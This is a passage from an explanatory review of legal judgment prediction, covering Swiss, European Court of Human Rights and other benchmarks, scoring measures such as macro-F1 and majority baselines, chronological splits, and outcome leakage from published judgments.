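# How reliable and fair are systems that predict court judgments? The evidence from benchmarks, experiments and courts

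## What legal judgment prediction is and how its accuracy is scored

In legal judgment prediction, a computer predicts the outcome of a court case from text or data describing it. The text may be a summary of the facts, a party's claim or a lower court's ruling, and some systems use a table of coded variables instead. In most research, the computer picks from a short list of outcomes that the researchers chose beforehand.

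The shortest list of possible outcomes has two entries. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) sorts about 85,000 rulings of the Federal Supreme Court, Switzerland's final court of appeal, into appeals upheld and appeals dismissed, and the system predicts which from the facts of the case. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) is a benchmark, or shared data set for comparing systems, built from decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal. It has four outcomes: the claimant wins, loses or partly wins, and "other".

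A case at the European Court of Human Rights can involve several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, so a system may have to predict whether each one was violated. Researchers call this a multi-label outcome. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) represents it as a row of K zeros and ones, where K is the number of articles and a 1 marks a violation. One version of the task has 66 articles. A 0 can mean either that the applicant invoked the article without success or that nobody raised it.

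In criminal cases, systems may also have to predict charges and sentences. CAIL2018, a data set of more than 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases, records the law articles, the charge and the prison term for each case. Given the facts of a case, a system might have to answer "theft" for the charge and "eight months" for the term. An answer of seven months would be much closer than one of five years, but both would be marked wrong if the score only counts right and wrong answers.

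*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) traces interest in the idea to at least the 1960s and cites a 1963 article by Reed Lawlor on what computers could do to analyse and predict judicial decisions. The current growth in work on legal text began after Aletras and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on 584 European Court of Human Rights cases about three Convention articles. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* gives the classifier's accuracy as 79%, though later researchers found that some of the input text had referred to the outcome. By 2019 researchers were using BERT, a language model that they could train further on a court's own cases, and since then they have also used large language models (LLMs), which can answer from a written instruction alone. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (2025) found that judgment prediction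 was the third most common legal use in the studies it covered, at 17%. All but one of those 24 prediction studies used a classification task, typically with two outcomes.

### Who would use a prediction, and what they would know

*Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* (Jacob de Menezes-Neto and Clementino, 2022) points out that lawyers and their clients already try to foresee results, and a lower-court judge may want to know whether a higher court would overturn a ruling. Niklaus and colleagues add that court clerks could use predictions to decide which cases to take first.

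Applicants, lawyers and judges do not have the same information. A person thinking of applying to the Strasbourg court has their own account of events and perhaps rulings from their own country's courts, usually in that country's language. A law firm preparing for a hearing has its written submissions. The judge has the material from both sides, but only late in the case. Medvedeva and McBride conclude that researchers should choose a user and a stage of proceedings first, then train and test the system on what that user would have at that stage. A score obtained on other material is a poor guide to how the system would perform for that user. Medvedeva and McBride also think that judges should not use such systems to decide cases, or even to check a draft decision against a prediction.

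A lawyer's advice may not count as "prediction", because lawyers seldom say flatly that a client will win or lose. They warn that the court may not accept the client's version of the facts, or that the law may change. A system that outputs a single label omits these warnings.

### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

Much of the disagreement about how well these systems work comes from using the word "prediction" for different tasks. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) separates outcome identification, outcome-based judgment categorisation and outcome forecasting.

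Outcome identification means finding a result that the text already states, which is useful for legal statistics but is not prediction. Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, wanted to know how many published eviction cases ended with the tenant having to leave. A search for words such as "eviction" in the decision part of the judgment was right in 86% of cases. It failed on sentences such as one stating that eviction was not necessary. A classifier trained on the last 2,500 characters of each judgment, where the verdict usually appears, was right in 92% of 350 test cases.

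In categorisation, researchers remove the verdict from a published judgment and give the system another part of the text, usually the facts, which it uses to assign the case to an outcome. *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, 2020) reports an average accuracy of 75% across nine Convention articles. The input no longer contains the verdict, but the court wrote that text while or after reaching its decision.

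Forecasting uses only documents or data that existed before the judgment. Such material is scarce, and the Strasbourg court is one of the few sources. For roughly 15–20% of applications, the court sends the government concerned a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, with questions to answer. It publishes this "communicated case", often years before judgment. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) presents a forecasting benchmark built from these documents. JURI SAYS, an online system, also makes forecasts from them. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, cautions that training on communicated cases alone may limit how well the system predicts the court's other outcomes.

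*A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) uses coded variables about each case, instead of text, to predict US Supreme Court decisions. Its model correctly predicted 70.2% of decisions from nearly two centuries.

Litigants and lawyers need forecasts, but few researchers have tried to make them. Medvedeva and McBride examined 171 papers on predicting court decisions and found that 12 used data suited to forecasting.

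Some researchers defend the broader use of "prediction". *The CLC-UKET Dataset* keeps the word on the ground that its inputs contain only facts and claims, with explicit information about the outcome removed. This answers the charge that the system merely looks up the result, but not the objection about timing, because the facts still come from a judgment, and a judge who knows the result may select and phrase them to fit it. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), who also study the Employment Tribunal, accept the stricter standard. They argue that the task, in its strongest form, allows no information that became available only after the decision. Such information is called leakage when it reveals the outcome, and it can inflate scores. Here, "prediction" is the general term, and "forecasting" applies only where the input predates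 the judgment.

### How a system reaches an answer

A fine-tuned classifier learns from past cases labelled with their outcomes. Researchers start with a model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and add a final layer that produces one score per outcome. For each of thousands of past cases, they feed in the facts, compare the scores with the court's decision, and adjust the model's internal numbers slightly so that the correct outcome would score higher next time. The prediction for a new case is the outcome with the highest score.

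Niklaus and colleagues trained their German-language classifiers on 35,452 appeals in this way. Standard BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and more than half of the texts were longer, so in one version they split each text into up to four segments, encoded each separately and combined the results. Because most appeals fail, a model could do well by learning little more than that, so they also showed it the successful appeals more often during training.

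A prompted LLM usually gets no training on the court's cases. Watson and colleagues gave DeepSeek v3.1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, a short description of one claim and a summary of the case facts, and told it to answer Win, Lose or Other from the claimant's side. The "zero-shot" prompt contained no examples, while the "few-shot" prompt always included the same five cases with their outcomes. They set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero.

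A classifier trained on thousands of labelled cases learns how often claims succeed in the court. An LLM given five examples cannot learn this rate from them, so it has to rely on whatever its general training contained about similar disputes.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, does not show which cases it gets wrong. To see that, researchers take one outcome at a time and count three things. True positives (TP) are cases in which both the system and the court gave that outcome. False positives (FP) are cases in which the system gave it and the court did not. False negatives (FN) are cases in which the court gave it and the system did not. Then:

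precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the Dutch test set, the courts refused eviction in 109 of 350 cases. Medvedeva and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 102 of these, but it also wrongly predicted "no eviction" in 22 cases where the court had ordered eviction. For "no eviction", its precision was therefore 102/124, or 0.82, its recall was 102/109, or 0.94, and its F1 was 0.88. For "eviction", its F1 was 0.94.

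There are two common ways to turn the figures for K outcomes into one score:

micro-F1 = 2 × (sum of TP) / (2 × sum of TP + sum of FP + sum of FN)

macro-F1 = (F1 of outcome 1 + … + F1 of outcome K) / K

Micro-F1 pools the counts across outcomes, so every case weighs the same. When each case has exactly one label, every mistake is a false positive for the outcome chosen and a false negative for the outcome missed, so micro-F1 equals accuracy. This does not hold for multi-label tasks, such as predicting Convention articles. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. Many papers multiply both scores by 100.

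The choice of measure matters most under class imbalance, when one outcome is much more common than the others. The German part of the Swiss test set holds 9,725 appeals, of which the court upheld 1,915 and dismissed 7,810. A program that ignores the facts and always answers "dismissed" would be right in 80.3% of these cases. For dismissals, its precision is 0.803 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. For upheld appeals, it has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. The macro-F1, which is the average of the two F1 scores, is about 0.445. The score of such a program is called the majority baseline, and a system's score on a given measure is evidence of predictive ability only if it beats this baseline.

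Now take an invented classifier that finds 1,000 of the upheld appeals, at the price of wrongly marking 1,500 dismissed ones as upheld.

| German test set, 9,725 appeals | Always "dismissed" | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld appeals found | 0 of 1,915 | 1,000 of 1,915 |
| Dismissed appeals marked as upheld | 0 of 7,810 | 1,500 of 7,810 |
| Micro-F1 (accuracy) | 80.3% | 75.2% |
| F1 for dismissals | 0.89 | 0.84 |
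| F1 for upheld appeals | 0 | 0.45 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.445 | 0.65 |

The classifier is less accurate than the program that ignores the facts, but only the classifier can tell any of the cases apart. The real BERT models on this test set show the same pattern, which is why Niklaus and colleagues prefer macro-F1. A classifier with a good macro-F1 can still mislead a particular user. When the invented classifier answers "upheld", it is right 1,000 times out of 2,500, so a client who appealed because of that answer would lose three times in five.

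Baselines also differ between courts, which makes accuracy figures hard to compare. Claimants lost 48.8% of the claims in the Employment Tribunal data of Watson and colleagues, so a model with 75% accuracy there would do far better than one that always gave the same answer. On the Swiss appeals, it would do worse. In the US Supreme Court data, always predicting that the Court will not reverse would be right about 60% of the time. The model of Katz and colleagues was right 70.2% of the time, but it missed half of the reversals (a recall of 0.50). None of these scores measures calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

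### Random and chronological test sets

Researchers test a system on cases they kept out of its training. In a random split, they pick these test cases at random. Aletras and colleagues used a common variant called ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the cases into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. In a chronological split, every test case is later than every training case. The Swiss benchmark uses a chronological split, with training cases from 2014 or earlier and test cases from 2017 to 2020.

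A random split lets a system train on cases decided after the ones it is tested on, which no one predicting a real case could do. If a court changes its reading of a rule in 2012, for example, a system tested on a 2013 case may have trained on dozens of cases from 2014 and 2015 that apply the new reading. When Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling trained on past Strasbourg cases and tested on later ones, average accuracy fell from 75% to between 58% and 68%. Changes in how the court interprets the law may explain part of the fall, as may new kinds of dispute.

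One Employment Tribunal judgment often decides several claims, so training a system on one claim would also give it the facts of the others. Watson and colleagues therefore kept all claims from the same judgment on the same side of the split between training and test data.

To forecast a judgment, a system must be trained on cases older than the test case and given a description of the test case written before its judgment. That 2020 experiment tested the system on later Strasbourg cases but gave it text from their finished judgments, so the system was still categorising cases rather than forecasting.

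Researchers testing an LLM do not control the split between training and test data, because the developer chose the training text and seldom publishes it. A judgment that was online before the model's training ended may be in that text, along with its outcome. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from programming. On one coding-contest website, GPT-4 solved most problems published before its training data ended and failed on later ones. Testing an LLM only on judgments published after its training ended guards against scoring it on outcomes it has memorized.

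## The Swiss Federal Supreme Court benchmark

Niklaus and colleagues built the Swiss benchmark from decisions that the Federal Supreme Court gave between 2000 and 2020. It contains 49,882 cases in German, 31,094 in French and 4,292 in Italian. The cases are not translations of one another. Most are labelled with an area of law and a canton of origin (one of Switzerland's 26 member states), so researchers can check whether a model does equally well across areas of law and cantons.

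These cases are hard to predict because lower courts have already ruled on each dispute, and the appeal often depends on a small part of those rulings.

### From six outcomes to two

A Swiss decision has an introduction, a statement of facts, the "considerations" (the court's legal reasoning) and the ruling. The models use only the facts. Court clerks told the researchers that the considerations take about 85% of the time spent drafting a decision and the facts about 10%. In penal law, the shares are 50% and 45%. Predicting from the facts is harder but more useful, because a prediction that needed the considerations would come after most of the work was done. However, clerks write the two sections together and often word the facts to support the reasoning.

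The researchers found the outcomes using search patterns that match set phrases in the text. One decision can answer several requests, so they kept only the main request. They then reduced the court's rulings to two labels.

| What the court decided on the main request | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Approved it | Labelled "approval" |
| Approved part of it | Labelled "approval" |
| Dismissed it | Labelled "dismissal" |
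| Dismissed part of it | Labelled "dismissal" |
| Approved one part and dismissed another | Removed the case |
| Found the appeal inadmissible, for example because of a formal defect | Removed the case |
| Wrote the case off, for example because the parties had settled | Removed the case |

This step reduced the dataset from 141,607 decisions with a known outcome to 85,268. It removed about 40% of the decisions overall, with losses of 41% in German, 37% in French and 49% in Italian. Niklaus and colleagues don't break down the removed cases by reason, so it is unclear how many were mixed and how many were inadmissible or written off.

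There were sensible reasons for removing these cases. The facts section does not mention a later settlement, so no model could infer one from it, and a case with two opposite labels would be a contradictory example for a model that has to choose one. But the removals limit what anyone can claim about ambiguous cases. Suppose a man appeals against both his conviction and his sentence, and the court confirms the conviction but shortens the sentence. If both points belong to his main request, his case is not in the benchmark. The scores therefore don't measure how a model would handle it, and a model trained on these data cannot answer "partly". The Employment Tribunal benchmark, by contrast, keeps "partly wins" as an outcome.

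The benchmark also merges partial outcomes with full ones, so an appellant who won a small part of the request gets the same label as one who won everything. This may affect few cases, because the court usually pairs a partial ruling with one of the opposite kind or with a finding of inadmissibility, and the benchmark excludes those pairs. The remaining cases are probably easier on average than the court's full workload, because the court ruled clearly for one side.

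A mixed outcome also doesn't mean the judges disagreed, since a panel can agree that an appeal should partly succeed. The labels do not record votes, so the 85,268 cases may include some that divided the judges but are not marked as such.

### The models and their scores

Niklaus and colleagues compared standard BERT, which reads only the first 512 tokens of a text, with two versions that read up to 2,048. BERT keeps track of word order with a learned set of numbers for each of its 512 positions. For "long BERT", the researchers copied these sets four times to cover the longer text. "Hierarchical BERT" encodes up to four blocks of text separately, then combines the results with a small extra network that reads the sequence of blocks forwards and backwards. Training either version takes at least four times as much computation as training standard BERT.

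The table below gives macro-F1, with accuracy in brackets, for BERT models pretrained on text in the relevant language. The models were then trained with over-sampling, which means successful appeals appeared more often in the training data. Each score is the average of five runs from different random starting points.

| Model | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "dismissed" | 44.5 (80.3) | 44.9 (81.5) | 44.8 (81.3) |
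| Simple classifier using word and phrase frequencies | 52.6 (65.4) | 56.6 (71.2) | 53.9 (67.4) |
| Standard BERT | 63.7 (74.0) | 58.6 (74.7) | 55.2 (76.1) |
| Long BERT | 67.9 (76.5) | 68.0 (77.2) | 59.8 (77.1) |
| Hierarchical BERT | 68.5 (77.1) | 70.2 (80.2) | 57.1 (75.8) |

Giving the models more of the facts clearly improved their scores, most of all in French, where the hierarchical model scored almost 12 points of macro-F1 higher than the standard one. The choice between the long and hierarchical versions matters less, because their German and French scores differ by about as much as scores vary between runs, and the Italian scores vary too much between runs to rank the two with confidence.

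None of these models is as accurate as a program that always answers "dismissed". That result depends partly on the training method. In an appendix, Niklaus and colleagues kept the original mix of cases and gave more weight to errors on successful appeals. The German long model then reached 81.9% accuracy, slightly better than the baseline, and a macro-F1 of 69.5. Both scores were higher than those of its over-sampled version. But the method was unreliable, because many of the other models, especially a multilingual one, learned only to answer "dismissed".

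The appendix also gives the models' average confidence. For the multilingual version of hierarchical BERT, it was 86.6% on German cases that the model got right and 69.3% on those it got wrong, so confidence was fairly high on average even for wrong answers. These averages do not show whether the model is well calibrated, which would require the share of correct answers at each level of confidence.

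### Differences by area of law, length, year and canton

Scores differ greatly between areas of law, which the overall scores do not show. These are the hierarchical model's results on the German test cases, next to the accuracy of always answering "dismissed" in each area.

| Area of law | Appeals upheld | Accuracy of always "dismissed" | Accuracy of the model | Macro-F1 of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
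| Penal | 21.0% | 79.0% | 88.4% | 82.6 |
| Social | 19.3% | 80.7% | 75.4% | 69.4 |
| Civil | 16.5% | 83.5% | 78.9% | 65.9 |
| Public | 20.6% | 79.4% | 64.8% | 53.7 |

In penal law, the model scores nine points higher than always predicting the same outcome would, although it scores lower overall. In public law it scores almost 15 points lower, and its macro-F1 is not far above the 50.0 achieved on the German cases by guessing at random in proportion to how often each outcome occurs.

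Niklaus and colleagues offer three explanations for the good results in penal law. Legal experts told them that Swiss penal decisions are more consistent, with fewer outliers. Penal courts must also decide in the defendant's favour when there is reasonable doubt. And clerks spend much more of their time on the facts in penal cases, so the text may contain more useful information. The researchers did not test any of these explanations. Class imbalance cannot explain the gap, because penal and public-law appeals succeed at almost the same rate. The reasonable-doubt rule does not appear to make penal appeals succeed more often, though it could still make their outcomes more regular. The explanation about clerks poses the biggest problem for the benchmark. If it is right, some of the model's success in penal law comes from how court staff wrote up the case, and a lawyer with only the client's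 file would not have that text.

Scores also fall as the facts get longer. Long BERT has a macro-F1 of 72.2 on texts of up to 512 tokens, 63.4 on those of 513 to 1,024, and 60.2 on those of 1,025 to 2,048. Niklaus and colleagues take longer facts as a sign of a more complex case. This is plausible, because long BERT can process all of these texts in full, so missing text cannot explain the drop. But they looked at one factor at a time, and long texts may be more common in the harder areas of law. The score drops further above 2,048 tokens, but only 94 cases are that long. The appendix gives much lower figures for the hierarchical model at almost every length (25.1 on the shortest texts). These are inconsistent with its overall score of 68.5 and are probably an error.

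The year of the decision made almost no difference to the scores. The hierarchical model scored 69.5 on cases from 2017 and 68.5 on those from 2020, although its training data ended in 2014. The researchers add that four years is a short period to look for change. Still, the stable scores are somewhat reassuring, given that accuracy fell on later Strasbourg cases.

For cantons, they used the French-language cases. The hierarchical model's macro-F1 ranged from 74.2 for appeals from Jura to 59.2 for those from Berne.

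| Origin of the case | Training cases | Appeals upheld in the test set | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jura | 425 | 15.7% | 74.2 |
| Geneva | 6,017 | 21.8% | 71.8 |
| Vaud | 5,684 | 17.0% | 71.1 |
| Neuchâtel | 1,226 | 14.9% | 70.8 |
| Fribourg | 1,121 | 14.7% | 68.1 |
| Federal bodies | 227 | 26.7% | 65.5 |
| Valais | 1,399 | 20.6% | 64.0 |
| Berne | 332 | 9.5% | 59.2 |

The researchers found no link between the cantons' differing scores and their number of training cases or share of appeals upheld. Jura, for example, has the best score but fewer than a tenth as many training cases as Geneva. The researchers concluded that the differences are either coincidence or caused by something else, perhaps social or economic factors.

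Chance may explain more of the differences between cantons than it seems to, because the small cantons have very few successful appeals. If the test set has the same mix of cantons as the training set, Berne has about 107 test cases, including about ten successful appeals. Getting two or three more of those ten right would move Berne's score by several points. The paper's margins of error reflect differences between training runs, not this shortage of cases. Valais's low score is harder to attribute to chance, because Valais has over four times as many training cases as Berne and still scores about seven points below Geneva and Vaud. FairLex, a benchmark included in the survey of legal data sets in *Computational Law* (Küçük and Can, 2025), reuses the Swiss cases to study such gaps between groups.

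### Training across languages, regions and areas of law

In *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis (2022) found that much of the gap between the Italian scores and the others in 2021 came from the software, not just from the shortage of Italian training cases (3,072, against 35,452 in German). When a text filled fewer than four blocks, the earlier program had padded the empty ones with markers that BERT normally uses for real text. The researchers corrected this and changed the network that combines the blocks. With the same Italian cases, the hierarchical model's macro-F1 rose from 57.1 to 68.2, and the gap between the best and worst language shrank from 13.1 points to 3.8. The 2021 results had therefore made Italian-language appeals look less predictable than they were.

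More training data also helped. The researchers machine-translated every training case into the other two languages, which tripled the training set to about 180,000 texts. They trained XLM-R, a model that covers about 100 languages, on all of them. In the best version, they left most of XLM-R unchanged and trained only small added layers called adapters. Average macro-F1 reached 71.6, and Italian now scored highest of the three languages, at 72.3.

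They also trained XLM-R on two languages and tested it on the third. Without adapters, it scored 68.1 on Italian cases after training only on German and French ones, compared with 65.9 after training only on the few Italian cases. Transfer worked less well for German, where the model scored only 58.4 after training on French and Italian cases.

For every region, a model trained on the whole country did better than one trained only on that region's cases. The score for Zurich rose from 65.5 to 69.2, for example, and the score for Italian-speaking Ticino from 66.0 to 70.9. Training on all areas of law together gave the best result in three of the four areas, although models trained on a single area did not do well on the others. A model trained only on civil law scored 45.5 on penal appeals, about the same as always predicting "dismissed".

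The extra training hardly changed the gap between areas of law. Public law reached 58.6 at best, while penal law stayed between 81 and 85. Public law had the most training data of the four areas, so a lack of examples does not explain the gap. This fits the view that public-law appeals are harder to predict from their facts, but it does not show which explanation for penal law's scores is right.

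The most ambitious experiment added about 30,000 cases from the Supreme Court of India, translated into the Swiss languages, to the training data. The best average macro-F1 score rose from 71.6 to 72.2, less than the differences between languages. Training on the Indian cases alone gave a score of about 50, no better than guessing. Niklaus and colleagues think the small gain came from having more cases, not from any similarity between Indian and Swiss law. The 2022 results are all macro-F1 scores, so they don't show whether the improved models are right more often than a program that always answers "dismissed".

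Larger models did not help much either. Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues tested five multilingual models on the Swiss cases as part of *LEXTREME*, a 2023 collection of 11 legal data sets. The smallest model had 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest had 560 million, but all five scored between 66.8 and 69.3. The researchers suggest that what a model learned beforehand matters less when there are this many training cases. Another possibility is that the facts section contains too little information to predict many of the outcomes, in which case no model of this kind could score much higher.

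### Cantonal courts and large language models

Stern, Vishvaksenan and colleagues (2023), in *One Law, Many Languages*, built a larger Swiss data set of 329,000 cases that includes decisions of the cantonal courts. They again used two labels and counted partial outcomes as full ones. The training cases run to 2015 and the test cases from 2018 to 2022. They gave each model either the facts or the considerations, which shows how much easier the task becomes when the model can read the court's reasoning.

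| Model | Macro-F1 from the facts | Macro-F1 from the considerations |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R (base version), fine-tuned | 60.9 | 79.7 |
| Swiss legal Longformer, fine-tuned | 65.4 | 86.4 |
| Swiss legal RoBERTa (large version), fine-tuned | 62.8 | 87.1 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 51.3 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA-2, prompted | 40.3 | 37.8 |

The two Swiss legal models were first trained on a large collection of Swiss rulings and laws and European Union legal texts, which gave them an advantage over XLM-R. All the fine-tuned models gained about 20 points or more when given the considerations. A study that gives its model the court's reasoning can therefore report a very good score that has little to do with predicting the result. Stern and colleagues treat the version that includes the reasoning as a check on whether a ruling matches its reasoning.

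When models predict from the facts, even the best score is below those on the original benchmark. The base version of XLM-R scored 69.3 on the original benchmark in the LEXTREME tests and 60.9 on this one. The new cases come from many more courts, their facts are longer, and up to seven years separate the last training case from the last test case. The researchers mention the time gap as a possible cause but did not separate its effect from those of the other differences.

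GPT-3.5, OpenAI's widely used model in 2023, did little better than chance on the facts, and LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, did worse. These scores are weak evidence about LLMs in general. The researchers used the same prompt for every model and did not try to improve it. They also cut off long texts, ran LLaMA-2 in a compressed form and used at most 1,000 cases from the validation set, while they tested the fine-tuned models on the full test set. GPT-3.5 scored only 61.9 even when it was given the considerations, which contain the court's reasons. It often failed to identify the result from a text that explains it, so the difficulty of predicting a future judgment does not fully explain its poor performance.

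Both models are several generations old by late 2026. Researchers do not seem to have published Swiss judgment-prediction scores for the LLMs of 2025 or 2026, and much of the Swiss work has moved to other tasks. *LEXam* (2025) lists summarising decisions, translating them, extracting citations and explaining predictions, and itself tests models on questions from 340 university law exams. Such questions can show whether a model reasons well about Swiss law, but not whether it would have predicted a judgment. *LEXam* also notes that tasks built with automatic search patterns, as the Swiss outcome labels were, may be less natural than tasks annotated by hand.

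A fair test of a current LLM would need decisions newer than its training data. These should not be hard to get, since Swiss courts publish decisions every day and the program that Stern and colleagues wrote can process them as they appear.

### What the scores mean for a court

Stern and colleagues say a court could, for example, use predictions to bring forward the cases of people in detention before trial who seem likely to be found not guilty.

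The benchmark gives some idea of how well a model could sort appeals. Because there are only two outcomes, a model's accuracy, its macro-F1 and the share of appeals upheld are enough to estimate roughly how many successful appeals it finds. By this estimate, the German hierarchical model of 2021 finds about 63% of them, and about 44% of the appeals it flags as successful do succeed, compared with 20% of all appeals. A clerk who read the flagged appeals first would reach many of the successful ones early, but would leave more than a third of the successful ones until later.

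The same calculation gives very different results for different chambers. In penal law, about 72% of the appeals the model flags succeed. In public law, about 26% do, compared with 21% of all public-law appeals, so public-law judges would gain almost nothing from the list.

These estimates assume a queue with no mixed, inadmissible or settled cases, which no real court has. The researchers could remove those cases because they already knew how each had ended. A clerk opening a new appeal does not know this, so the model would have to label every appeal. It would also have to work from the complaint, which is in one party's words, because Stern and colleagues describe a process in which the court receives the complaint, sends it to a chamber and informs the other side before a clerk writes the facts. Stern and colleagues use the facts as the closest available substitute, and no score on either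 Swiss data set shows how much accuracy would be lost by using complaints instead.

The data also contain no judges or clerks using a prediction, so they cannot show whether a clerk would read an appeal less carefully after seeing "dismissed, 87%", or whether sorting the queue would shorten anyone's wait. The benchmark is useful for comparing methods on the same cases. The researchers learned from such comparisons that reading more of the facts helps and that a software problem caused some of the Italian gap. In the 2022 paper, Niklaus and colleagues write that such systems should only assist human experts and should come with notices about their limits. Their figures show that the model barely does better than guessing in public-law cases, and a notice for those cases would have to include that.

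## What published judgments give away and leave out

Most research on judgment prediction, including the Swiss benchmark, takes the facts of a case from the judgment itself. Those facts reflect the judge's choices. At first instance, the two sides usually give different accounts, revise them to answer each other, and call witnesses who may change their earlier statements. The judge decides which account to believe and writes down the parts that matter under the relevant legal rules. Medvedeva and McBride conclude that the facts in a judgment can differ from earlier accounts in substance and form.

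Such a text can reveal the outcome even after researchers delete the verdict. Some phrases point directly to it, such as Watson and colleagues' examples of "not accepted", said of evidence, and "failed to establish", said of a party. The choice of facts can also point to the outcome, and that is harder to detect. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Strasbourg court may stress national authorities' failures when it finds a violation and their efforts to reform when it finds none. Court staff draft the facts section during the proceedings but do not finish it until the judges have decided.

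### Scores from documents that predate the judgment

Medvedeva and McBride surveyed 171 English-language papers published between 2014 and August 2023. Of these, 78 concern Chinese courts and at least 27 concern the European Court of Human Rights. Many report scores above 90%, and one reports 99% for French courts. Twelve papers used data suited to forecasting, and only seven of those used text. Three more may have used suitable data but kept it private, so outsiders cannot check, for example, whether "the value of the claim" came from the first filing or from the judgment.

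The 12 papers cover nine courts and report accuracy between 56% and 79%. The table shows most of the scores that Medvedeva and McBride collected. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely predictions match outcomes, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Court or type of case | Material available beforehand | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg court, 2020 study | Communicated cases | 75% accuracy |
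| Strasbourg court, 2021 study | Communicated cases | 65–68% accuracy |
| German tax appeals | Lower-court decisions | F1 of 0.57 |
| Brazilian federal appeals | Lower-court decisions | MCC of 0.37 |
| US class actions | Plaintiffs' claims | 67% accuracy |
| Motions in US civil cases | Complaints | 61% accuracy |
| US cases | Lawyers' briefs | MCC of 0.48 |
| US Supreme Court | Coded variables | 70% accuracy |
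| US Supreme Court | Coded variables and oral argument | 74% accuracy |
| US asylum cases | Case data, weather and news trends | Up to 79% accuracy |

These scores cannot be ranked against each other because the courts have different majority baselines. The absence of leakage does not fully explain why the scores are low, because a complaint also gives only one side's account. A system that predicts appeals from lower-court rulings learns only from cases that somebody chose to appeal.

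Raw complaints also lack the legal sorting that officials do later. Medvedeva and colleagues cite an American study that predicted whether a bar association would investigate a complaint against a lawyer. Predictions based on the text of the complaint had a weighted F1 of 0.52, and adding the codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70.

### The same Strasbourg cases, before and after judgment

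The Strasbourg records allow a closer test of how much the source of the text matters, which comparing different courts cannot show. For their 2021 forecasting benchmark, Medvedeva and colleagues linked communicated cases to the judgments that followed. They trained the same kinds of model twice, once on the communicated cases and once on the facts sections of the final judgments. Both versions used the same training cases and the same test cases, and each test year came after the training years. The models predicted whether the court found a violation of at least one article.

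For 2019, hierarchical BERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 on the final judgments and 0.64 on the communicated cases. These are the study's best-known figures, but 2019 had the widest gap of the five years tested. The table also includes a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler classifier that weighs words and short phrases.

| Test year | SVM, final judgments | SVM, communicated cases | Hierarchical BERT, final judgments | Hierarchical BERT, communicated cases |
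|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

From 2016 to 2018, hierarchical BERT scored 16 to 18 points lower on the earlier documents than on the final judgments. In 2020 the gap disappeared because scores on the final judgments fell sharply. The researchers checked for changes in text length, vocabulary, the mix of states and the court's policies, but found no explanation and treated the year as an anomaly.

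The more advanced model beat the SVM on final judgments by 5 to 13 points in every year except 2020. On communicated cases, the two were within two points of each other in all five years. A researcher who chose between them by their scores on final judgments would have expected an advantage in forecasting that did not exist. This weakens the case for using the usual benchmarks to compare methods.

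Leakage is only one possible cause of the gap. The final facts sections are slightly longer than the communicated cases, at about 2,000 words against 1,800, but length does not explain the gap. When the researchers cut the final facts to the length of the communicated cases and retrained the SVM, it did about as well as before (0.83 for 2019, for example, against 0.79 with the full text). A bigger difference is that a communicated case gives only the applicant's account, while the final judgment also draws on the state's reply. With only the applicant's side, the models were worse at recognising non-violations than violations, as one would expect if the missing reply mattered. The gap therefore combines hindsight with missing information, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

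The online system JURI SAYS repeats this kind of forecast every month. It downloads the new documents, trains a model on everything except the latest month, and predicts that month's judgments (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, *JURI SAYS*, 2020). In 2020 its database held 4,929 communicated cases with known outcomes, and the researchers reported 75% accuracy. How good that is depends on how often the court finds a violation. In the 2021 study, violations made up 58% of the 2019 test cases and 67% of those from 2020. For 2020, the best forecasting model was right 65% of the time, so always answering "violation" would have done slightly better.

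COHUBICOL's *JURI SAYS*, an outside assessment from October 2021, found that accuracy varied a great deal from month to month. It also noted that the site shows a prediction only once the court has published its judgment, although the method could forecast pending cases. Publishing those forecasts would come close to the test that Medvedeva and McBride consider most reliable, in which researchers predict the outcomes of undecided cases and then wait for the court to rule.

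### Cues from formatting

Some cues in judgments have nothing to do with what happened to the applicant. Santosh and colleagues examined an older Strasbourg data set of about 11,000 cases, where the task is simply to predict whether the court found a violation. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were applications the court had declared inadmissible, often for a procedural reason such as a missed deadline. The data set labelled them all "no violation".

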